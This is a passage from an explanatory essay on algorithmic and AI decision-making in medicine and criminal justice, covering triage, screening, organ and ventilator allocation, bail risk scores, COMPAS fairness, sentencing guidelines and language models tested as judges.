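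Many tests use simulated cases instead of real patients. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used recorded conversations from real triage because most earlier studies had used simulated cases. The newest models are still being tested on simulated cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 50 written cases, some with deliberately misleading clues. Such cases can be an inexpensive way to find dangerous gaps in knowledge. But whoever writes the case has already decided which facts matter, which is a large part of the nurse's job. A real patient may not mention that his pain started after a fall, and a system that relies on text has no record that he looks grey unless someone enters it.

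### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Matching doctors' decisions is a weak standard for an algorithm if the doctors are often wrong. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer used patients' outcomes as the standard instead. Using data from roughly a quarter of a million emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015, they trained a model to predict whether a test for blocked heart arteries would find something to treat. They then compared its predictions with the doctors' choices.

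Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as very low risk, and those tests rarely found anything. They also left many high-risk patients untested. A desire for caution or fees could explain the unnecessary tests, but it can't alone explain why doctors also failed to test high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs like chest pain.

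The doctors could have had good reasons that weren't in the data, and because of selective labels, the test results alone can't show whether they did. Mullainathan and Obermeyer got around this in two ways. First, they looked at what happened to untested patients over the following weeks and found that those with high predicted risk had heart attacks and died at worrying rates. Second, they used the fact that some shifts test more patients than others for reasons unrelated to which patients arrive. High-risk patients who arrived during a high-testing shift were less likely to die, while low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests.

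This is better evidence against the doctors than for automation, because the model never ordered a test. The data are also more than ten years old, and blood tests for heart damage have improved since. Most later triage studies have not adopted the method. Nedos and colleagues, for example, went back to treating physicians' decisions as the right answer.

### Software that acts without a clinician

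Regulators have let software act alone in a few tasks where it can decide only one kind of case. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such program, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), in 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and a family doctor's office can use it without an eye specialist. The FDA has since authorised competitors.

In England, when a family doctor suspects skin cancer, a program called DERM can assess a photograph of the lesion. In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. In the European Union, a program called ChestLink has been certified since 2022 to report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist.

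| Task | What the software can settle alone | Measured misses | Who gets the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | Patient returns for another test in 12 months | About 13% of patients with more than mild disease | Eye specialist |
| Skin lesions | Lesion is benign and needs no dermatologist | About 4% of skin cancers | Dermatologist |
| Chest X-rays | X-ray is normal | About 1% of abnormal X-rays | Radiologist |

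In all three, the software defers to a clinician on uncertain cases as well as serious ones. In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, the program couldn't use the photographs of about 4% of patients, and such patients need to see a specialist. DERM can't assess some lesions, such as those hidden by hair or a tattoo, so a dermatologist has to.

The harm from a missed case depends partly on whether a later check can catch it. Diabetic eye damage usually develops over years, so a patient the program wrongly clears will often have another chance at the next yearly test. A missed melanoma is harder to correct. Of 1,000 patients referred by family doctors, perhaps 60 have skin cancer, and a program that misses 4% of cancers would wrongly clear two or three of them. Nobody takes a biopsy of a mole that the software has classified as harmless, so the hospital may learn of the error only if the patient comes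 back. NICE also asked for more evidence on people with black or brown skin, who were scarce in the studies.

The figure for chest X-rays comes from a 2023 study by Louis Plesner and colleagues, who ran ChestLink on the past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The program wrongly called 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays normal. The radiologists' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal cases, although a radiologist may leave out a finding that doesn't matter for the patient. The program cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study. It could have cleared more if the hospitals had accepted more misses.

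### The MASAI trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist still read every scan, but only those with the highest scores got a second reading.

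Researchers can't find every cancer that screening misses, because they don't biopsy every woman who appears healthy. In a trial of AI-supported mammography, they instead counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without (about 93). Chance could easily explain the difference, but researchers designed the trial to show only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

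Screening also caught more of the cancers in the AI group, 80.5% compared with 73.8% in the other group. According to epocrates, both groups had the same specificity, 98.5%, so the extra detection didn't come from a higher rate of false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts earlier results that showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

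A 44% cut means that 100 women's scans need about 112 readings instead of 200. Almost all of the saving comes from dropping the second radiologist. In the Danish study, only one radiologist read each X-ray, and leaving the safest cases to software would have spared radiologists about 8% of the X-rays. The tasks differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a hospital that wants to save its specialists' time may not need software that works alone.

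*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), which reports the final results of the MASAI trial in the Lancet, concludes that health services may consider adopting the method. MASAI is much stronger evidence than anything available for emergency triage because it randomly assigned real patients and followed them for about two years. It supports replacing the second reader in Swedish breast screening, but it did not test screening without any human reader.

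### When cost stood in for need

A screening programme looks for something that a biopsy can confirm. Health systems also use software to decide who needs extra care, and need is harder to define. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in 2019 by Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Mullainathan, is the best-known account of what can go wrong. American hospitals were using a commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that gave the chronically ill more nursing and easier access to appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, but their doctors could still decide whether to enrol them.

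The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost over the next year, as a proxy for how much care they would need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care and received less of it. As a result, at the score required for automatic entry, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers simulated a system that closed this gap, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 18% to 47%.

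The researchers found the problem because they could compare the scores with separate records of illness, such as blood pressure and diagnoses. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in tools like this one. Hospitals can comply without giving up algorithms, but someone has to check that each algorithm predicts what the hospital cares about.

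### Turning values into a ranking

An extra nurse can sometimes be hired, but a donated liver goes to one patient and not to the others. Transplant services have therefore had to say in public how they rank people. Most of their scores start from two predictions for each patient: survival without a transplant and survival with one. A general form is

score = *a* × (survival with transplant) − *b* × (survival without transplant)

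If *a* is zero, the score ranks patients by need alone, and the person likely to die soonest comes first. If *b* is zero, the organ goes to whoever would live longest with it, even if that person could safely wait. If the two are equal, the score measures benefit, the extra survival the transplant brings.

The United States used a score of this kind to allocate donor lungs from 2005 to 2023. It measured survival in days over one year and set *a* at 1 and *b* at 2, so urgency counted double.

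| Patient | Days without transplant | Days with transplant | Score if *b* = 1 | Score if *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 220 | 160 | 100 |
| Ben | 120 | 300 | 180 | 60 |

Ben comes first when days gained and urgency are weighted equally, because he gains more days, but doubling the weight on urgency puts Ana first because she is closer to death.

In 2023 a new American score replaced it. Urgency and survival over the five years after transplant now each carry 25% of the weight. Another 25% favors children and past living donors, 15% favors patients who are hard to match because of their blood type, immune system or height, and 10% depends on how difficult it is to move the lungs. Before setting these weights, the transplant network asked patients, doctors and the public to compare the goals in pairs and say which mattered more. An expert committee made the final decision, but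 the weights are public, so anyone can read and dispute them.

The United States allocates donor livers mainly by need, using a score that predicts how soon a patient will die without a transplant. The formula misjudges some patients, and UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes how a national board of transplant doctors reviews requests for exceptions. A doctor who finds something important that the formula missed must convince colleagues that it is real.

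### The UK liver score and younger patients

The United Kingdom chose to allocate donor livers by benefit. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in 2013 looked for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. It recommended giving equal weight to predicted survival on the list and predicted survival after a transplant. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built a model for each prediction, then simulated how the combined score would have allocated livers among patients whose data they hadn't used to fit the models.

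The scheme began in March 2018. When a suitable liver becomes available, the most urgent patients and several other groups, including many children, come first. For each remaining patient of roughly the right weight and blood group, the computer then calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient with the highest score is offered the liver. A surgeon can refuse the liver for that patient but can't give it to another, so the choice between patients is fully automated even though a person approves every operation.

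Some patients need a transplant because of symptoms such as unbearable itching but aren't expected to die soon, so a score based on survival would rank them near the bottom. The computer therefore runs a lottery before ranking anyone, with a 10% chance that the liver goes to a separate list for these and other unusual cases, ordered by waiting time. The 10% reflects the share of new registrations that belong on this list.

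Charities for people with liver disease say the main score treats younger adults unfairly. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, points out that the score counts only five years of survival, because longer records weren't available when statisticians designed it. A simplified example shows how much this can matter. It treats each patient's survival as known, while the real score averages over many possibilities.

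| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Real gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4 | 30 | 26 | 1 |
| Aged 65 | 1.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 3.5 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years but gets the lower score. A transplant can't add much survival time within five years for someone who was likely to live through most of that period without one. Older patients tend to do worse while waiting, and the extra decades a young person might live afterwards don't count. PSC Support quotes a 2024 modelling study in The Lancet Healthy Longevity which found that older patients too well to meet the usual standard for joining the list could outrank much sicker young ones.

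Older patients also have a case for keeping the five-year limit. After the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages. That is a success if the aim is to stop age from affecting a patient's chance of dying while waiting. Without the limit, a score that counted every future year would put most people over 60 behind most people under 40. A forecast of survival 30 years after surgery would also rely on patients who had their transplants in the 1990s, when treatment was different. A ten-year limit would be a compromise. Any limit the service picks will favour some age groups over others, even if it originally chose five years because it lacked data.

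The scheme's overall results are not clear-cut. It aims to gain more life-years from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* puts the figure at 6% to 12% in the years since, with no significant change in survival one year after transplant. Some years were clearly better than before, but at least one was not. The pandemic also disrupted the scheme for part of this time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the pandemic's effects from those of the score.

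Doctors have reduced the effect on younger patients by using livers that the score does not allocate. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, rather than donors who are brain-dead, go to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient. These made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft official review in September 2025, calls this arrangement a lifeline for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease often diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties. The charity wants centres to keep this discretion until a new score has proved fair. That is reasonable, though patients may not benefit if their centre uses its discretion differently.

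The draft review recommended that a future score not use age as an unadjusted variable. According to PSC Support, it also proposed a simpler score that patients could calculate themselves, some measure of quality of life, and a right of appeal. The charity was alarmed to read in the review that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. Officials can act faster than that, as they did in May 2023 when they stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital in the score, although this factor had been statistically significant.

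The people responsible for the ranking can take years to correct it, even though a computer can rank every patient within seconds of an offer. The British Liver Trust explains that senior managers at the transplant service have the final say on the review's proposals. In late 2025, the service's statisticians were still helping to evaluate the changes, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

### Rationing ventilators

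In the spring of 2020, hospitals in several countries feared they would run out of ventilators. Many American states and hospitals already had plans for allocating them or wrote plans quickly. Most plans used the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the results, so a higher total means a sicker patient. These plans differed in how they used the score.

New York's 2015 guidelines first exclude people who are likely to die almost immediately even with treatment. Among those who need a ventilator, patients with a SOFA score of 7 or less get the highest priority, and those with 8 to 11 come next. Patients with equal priority are chosen at random. Priority depends only on whether the patient is expected to survive the present illness. In 2020, Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published a framework that also considers survival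 afterwards. It gives 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score and adds 2 points for a serious long-term illness, or 4 for one likely to kill within a year. The patient with the fewest points comes first.

| Patient | SOFA score | Other illness | New York | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 7 | Heart failure, likely to die within a year | First | 2 + 4 = 6 points, second |
| Dora | 10 | None | Second | 3 + 0 = 3 points, first |

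Carl is more likely to survive the next few weeks, but Dora has more to gain if she survives. Disability groups objected that points for long-term illness would count against disabled people. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines in April 2020 after the federal health department received such a complaint.

A more basic weakness that all the plans shared was that the SOFA score turned out to predict Covid deaths poorly. In 2021 Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it on 675 patients who had needed ventilators for Covid pneumonia. Given one patient who died and one who survived, using the score to tell which was which would have been right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 66% for age alone. Other researchers found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, which would have lowered their priority.

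Many plans would have used age only to break ties, if at all, because the planners thought ranking people by age was unfair. That was a legitimate reason to give up some accuracy. But they chose SOFA because it was familiar and looked objective, and few had tested it on patients with the disease in question before making it the basis for allocating ventilators.

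## Could an algorithm decide bail and sentences?

Hospitals that used the SOFA score could find out within weeks how badly it predicted deaths. Courts get much less feedback. A bail judge can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem, and some aims of sentencing have no measurable outcome. The same judge sometimes handles both decisions, but bail is much closer to a pure prediction problem than sentencing is.

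A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, so the court may not punish him. In most American states, the judge considers whether he will miss his court date or commit another crime. New York judges are supposed to consider only the first. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) says that even this prediction is very difficult because people handle probabilities badly.

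US federal law gives judges a longer list of aims for sentencing. A sentence should reflect the seriousness of the offence, deter crime, protect the public from the defendant, and provide any training or treatment he needs. Judges also sometimes show mercy, for instance to a man who is dying. Of these aims, only protecting the public depends mainly on predicting what the defendant will do. Rehabilitation depends on how a programme would change him, which is harder to predict, and deterrence depends on how other people respond when they hear about the sentence. The punishment he deserves depends on what he did and how much he was to blame, so his later behaviour can't show that the judge got it wrong.

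### The New York bail simulation

In the best-known test of an algorithm for bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on some of the cases to predict failure to appear in court from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or sex, and tested it on other cases. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

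In the main simulation, the algorithm ranked defendants by risk and detained the riskiest first. When it released someone the judge had jailed, the researchers assumed he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The results per 1,000 defendants are below.

| Policy | Detained | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, detaining as many people | 264 | 85 |
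| Algorithm, allowing as many failures | 153 | 113 |

The published abstract describes these gains as up to 24.7% less crime or up to 41.9% less jailing, but "crime" in the main simulation means failure to appear in court. A city would have to choose among 28 fewer missed court dates, 111 fewer people in jail, or a smaller reduction in both, depending on how much it values each.

The assumption about similar files could be wrong, as in the earlier example of the relative who vouches for a defendant. The comparison between lenient and strict judges relies less on that assumption. In that comparison, the algorithm and the stricter judges both jailed more defendants than the lenient judges did, and for the same increase in jailing, the algorithm prevented about twice as many failures to appear.

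Critics also say that judges may care about things the model doesn't predict. A judge might accept more missed court dates to avoid releasing someone violent, or to avoid jailing even more Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities. Their algorithm reduced every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, and when they required equal release rates for each racial group, failures to appear still fell by about 23%. They couldn't check every aim a judge might have. If a judge releases a risky defendant because he is his children's only caregiver, the simulation counts her decision as a mistake.

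Judges also see things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. To test whether this helps, the researchers trained a second model to copy the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. This model did better than the judges, just as Goldberg's models outperformed his clinicians. Whatever the judges noticed in court seems to have made their decisions worse on average, though some judges may still use it well.

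Rambachan later tested whether any reasonable preferences and private information could explain the judges' choices. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher, because a judge whose choices can be explained this way may still make such mistakes.

These results make a good case for using predictions in bail decisions. The case for full automation is weaker, because no court has let the algorithm decide by itself. The University of Chicago Crime Lab later built an algorithm for New York City, with support from the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency, but it only advises judges (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021).

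Ranking defendants by risk also doesn't show whether a court could lower that risk without detaining them. Many people miss court because they forget the date. In 2020 Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21% among New Yorkers summoned for minor offences. Those people weren't facing detention, so the effect on riskier defendants could be different, but reminders cost almost nothing and don't require jailing anyone.

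Some people object to using any prediction to decide bail. Julia Dressel, who has studied risk scores, told Yale Scientific that courts shouldn't take away anyone's liberty on the basis of risk before a fair trial. She was praising a New York law that took effect in January 2020 and required judges to release most people charged with non-violent offences without setting bail, whatever their risk. Legislators have since narrowed it. A rule like this is a mechanical decision procedure that treats people with the same charge alike without predicting anything.

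### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

A county that wants to rank defendants by risk has to decide what would make the ranking fair. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, gave to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people who weren't charged with a new crime within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were charged again, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had received a low score.

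The company that sold COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because it meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had correct figures, but they were measuring different things, and a tool generally can't satisfy both measures when one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose a tool gives everyone either a high or a low score. If 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend in each group, the tool is equally calibrated for both.

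| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Low score | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Base rate of reoffending | 40% | 30% |
| High score among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600, or 33% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| Low score among those who do reoffend | 100 of 400, or 25% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

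A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a high score as one in group B, even though the tool does not use group membership and a given score indicates the same risk in both groups.

A little algebra shows that this isn't an accident of the numbers. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *m* the share of reoffenders who get a low score, and *v* the share of high scorers who reoffend. The high scorers who reoffend make up *b* × (1 − *m*) of the group. There are (1 − *v*)/*v* high scorers who don't reoffend for each one who does. Dividing by the share of the group that doesn't reoffend gives the false-alarm rate:

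*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *b*, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless prediction is perfect and there are no false alarms. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had already proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

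A county can still equalise the false-alarm rates by treating people with the same score differently depending on their group. Suppose it detains everyone with a high score. To raise group B's false-alarm rate to 33%, it would also have to detain about 167 low-scoring people from that group, 133 of whom wouldn't reoffend. To lower group A's rate to 14%, it would have to release about 286 of that group's high scorers, 171 of whom would reoffend. The county may decide that either is worth it, but it can't settle the question by collecting more data. Getting rid of the algorithm wouldn't settle it either, because a judge who decides alone faces the same trade-off, and nobody tabulates her errors.

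How much an equality requirement reduces an algorithm's advantage depends on the place. In the New York simulation, requiring equal release rates, a third standard of fairness, reduced it only slightly. The measured base rates may also be wrong, since arrests are a proxy for crime. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes models trained on convictions instead of arrests, so that a groundless arrest doesn't count as a crime. But conviction data omit crimes that don't lead to a conviction, and whether a crime leads to one depends partly on police and prosecutors.

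COMPAS uses more than 130 variables that its maker hasn't disclosed, yet *Psychological AI* notes that it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In the 2018 study behind this claim, by Dressel and Hany Farid, the workers got immediate feedback, which bail judges don't. But the study also found that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS, so a court has little reason to buy a secret formula.

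### The federal sentencing guidelines

Courts tried mechanical sentencing long before anyone suggested using AI for it. In 1974 researchers gave 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the same case files. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Findings like this helped persuade Congress to set up the US Sentencing Commission in 1984, and the commission's guidelines took effect in 1987.

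The guidelines work as a grid with 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. Suppose a man robs a bank of a small sum and threatens to kill the cashier. Robbery starts at level 20. The guidelines add two levels because the money belonged to a bank and two more for the death threat, which makes 24. Pleading guilty early usually lowers the level by three. His earlier sentences add points that determine his category, from I for little or no record to VI for the longest. The judge then finds the range in months where his level and category meet on the grid.

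| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (early guilty plea) | 37–46 | 46–57 | 77–96 |
| 24 (convicted at trial) | 51–63 | 63–78 | 100–125 |

A short program could do this once someone had established the facts. The value judgements are in the numbers, such as the two levels for a death threat. The commission couldn't settle whether sentences should aim to give offenders what they deserve or to control crime, so it started from average past sentences and adjusted some of them, rather than deriving the numbers from a theory of punishment.

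Judges originally had to stay within the range unless a case had a feature the commission hadn't adequately considered, which is a legal version of Meehl's broken leg. This changed with *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, which gave a range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that he had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and Booker got 30 years.

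The Supreme Court held that this violated his right to a jury trial, because a binding rule had lengthened his sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The court could have required juries to find all such facts, but instead it made the guidelines advisory. It objected to who had found the facts, not to calculating a sentence from them, so an AI that read the file and found its own facts would raise the same problem if its sentence were binding.

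The grid made judges' sentences more alike. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated in 1999 that the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% before the guidelines to about 11% in the first years after them. Crystal Yang found that differences between judges roughly doubled after *Booker*. She compared judges in the same courthouse, who receive cases at random, so differences in the crimes they see are unlikely to explain the increase.

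More equal sentences weren't always more just, though. Until 2010, federal law treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and the guidelines built this ratio into the grid. The ratio was applied consistently to crack defendants, who were mostly Black. Judges who thought it indefensible mostly had to apply it until the Supreme Court allowed them to depart from it in 2007. The guidelines also gave prosecutors more power, because prosecutors choose the charge, which largely determines the row of the grid.

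### Risk scores at sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The state hoped to keep the least risky quarter of them out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

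Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame for a burglary than a 45-year-old. Youth is therefore a reason for a longer sentence if the aim is to protect the public, and for a shorter one if the aim is to punish in proportion to blame.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that desert alone would justify 12 months for the 19-year-old and 20 for the 45-year-old, while protecting the public would justify 24 and 8. If a court gives protection a weight of *w* and desert a weight of 1 − *w*, the two sentences are

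19-year-old: 12 × (1 − *w*) + 24 × *w* = 12 + 12*w*

45-year-old: 20 × (1 − *w*) + 8 × *w* = 20 − 12*w*

They are equal when *w* is 1/3. Below that the older man gets the longer sentence, and above it the younger one does. As with the Fed's two goals, Congress listed the purposes of federal sentences but never set the weights.

Stevenson and Doleac add that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors, since some apparent errors may be deliberate leniency. This could also apply to the New York bail figures. Youth is a weaker reason for leniency in bail decisions, because bail isn't a punishment, but a judge may still dislike sending a teenager to jail.

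Judges can also interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's wealth. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about fictional defendants, with or without a risk estimate. The estimate reduced the probability of a jail or prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer defendants.

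Wisconsin's supreme court limited the use of such scores in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and he got six years in prison. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its formula was secret, and that a score based on other people's behaviour denied him an individual sentence.

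He lost, but the court held that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may use it for questions like whether a defendant would be safe under supervision in the community, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is a trade secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minorities.

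The limits are sensible but hard to enforce. A judge can honestly give other reasons without knowing how much the score affected her, and the evidence from Virginia suggests that scores do change sentences.

### Language models as judges

A risk score gives a judge one number, while a language model can read the whole file and write the judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

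This experiment measured what influences a decision, not whether the decision is legally correct or just. The comparison also included only 31 human judges, about eight for each of the four versions of the case.

Their next experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, did test legal correctness. It used a case that 61 federal judges had decided, about which state's law applies to a car accident. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, in some versions a Wyoming court has to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, a South Dakota court applies a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law.

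| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |

Tossing a coin would score 50%, since there are two possible answers. Posner and Saran don't take the judges' startling result as proof that judges are careless. A standard gives a judge some room to avoid a result she thinks unfair, and a researcher who has settled on one right answer will count her choice as an error. That explanation works less well for the fixed rule. The judges also didn't favour the more sympathetic side here, so it isn't clear what they were using their discretion for.

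The newest models in the table are about a year old, so their successors can probably answer questions like this too. Writing a whole judgment is harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears disputes over public contracts, and members of the board marked the answers. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. One examiner said of an answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." Another language model gave the answers very different marks, so a court couldn't rely on one model to check another. This test also measured legal correctness, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

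*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) came closest to testing justice. It compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, used cases in which following the legal rule would lead to an unfair result. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be just. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict what a judge would do. These models weren't the strongest even when the study appeared. The experiments show that models and people weigh law and justice differently, but they can't show whose weighing is better because the cases had no single correct answer.

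The same study found that the models' answers varied much less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found the same when it asked models and people 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts use constantly, although the average answers were often close. If half the public thinks a two-week delay is reasonable and half doesn't, a model that always gives the average answer hides the disagreement.

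A model can answer the same question consistently and still respond to facts that shouldn't matter. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) ran 16 models on Chinese criminal cases while changing details such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, and found widespread inconsistency and bias in the sentences. A model has much less room for bias when applying a clear rule than when choosing a prison term between three and ten years, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which models ignored sympathy. Those experiments asked for a ruling rather than a number of months, so *LLMs on Trial* is the more relevant test for sentencing.

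### Where courts already use AI

In 2020, the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing software that recommends sentences, first for drug possession and rape. It used data on cases from 2014 to 2019, and judges could depart from its recommendations. Chinese courts have used software that finds similar past cases and warns judges when a draft sentence is out of line with them. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place.

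Such systems can measure only how closely a sentence fits earlier ones. Researchers in China have tried to include the reasoning too. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), one language model picks out the facts that should affect a prison term and another rates how well it did. On 200 cases, these ratings agreed fairly well with those of three legal experts. The system still learns what courts do, including anything they do badly.

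Reports of robot judges are often exaggerated. *All Rise* (Chesterman, 2022) describes a Chinese judge with a face and hairstyle designed by computer scientists, but the Beijing court that introduced such an avatar in 2019 used it to help with routine tasks. The French account of Posner and Saran's GPT-5 study repeats the story that Estonia launched a robot judge for small claims in 2019. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it wasn't developing one. *AI Jurisprudence* (Datzov, 2024) nevertheless reports that many courts around the world have adopted some kind of automated adjudicator or judicial "employee".

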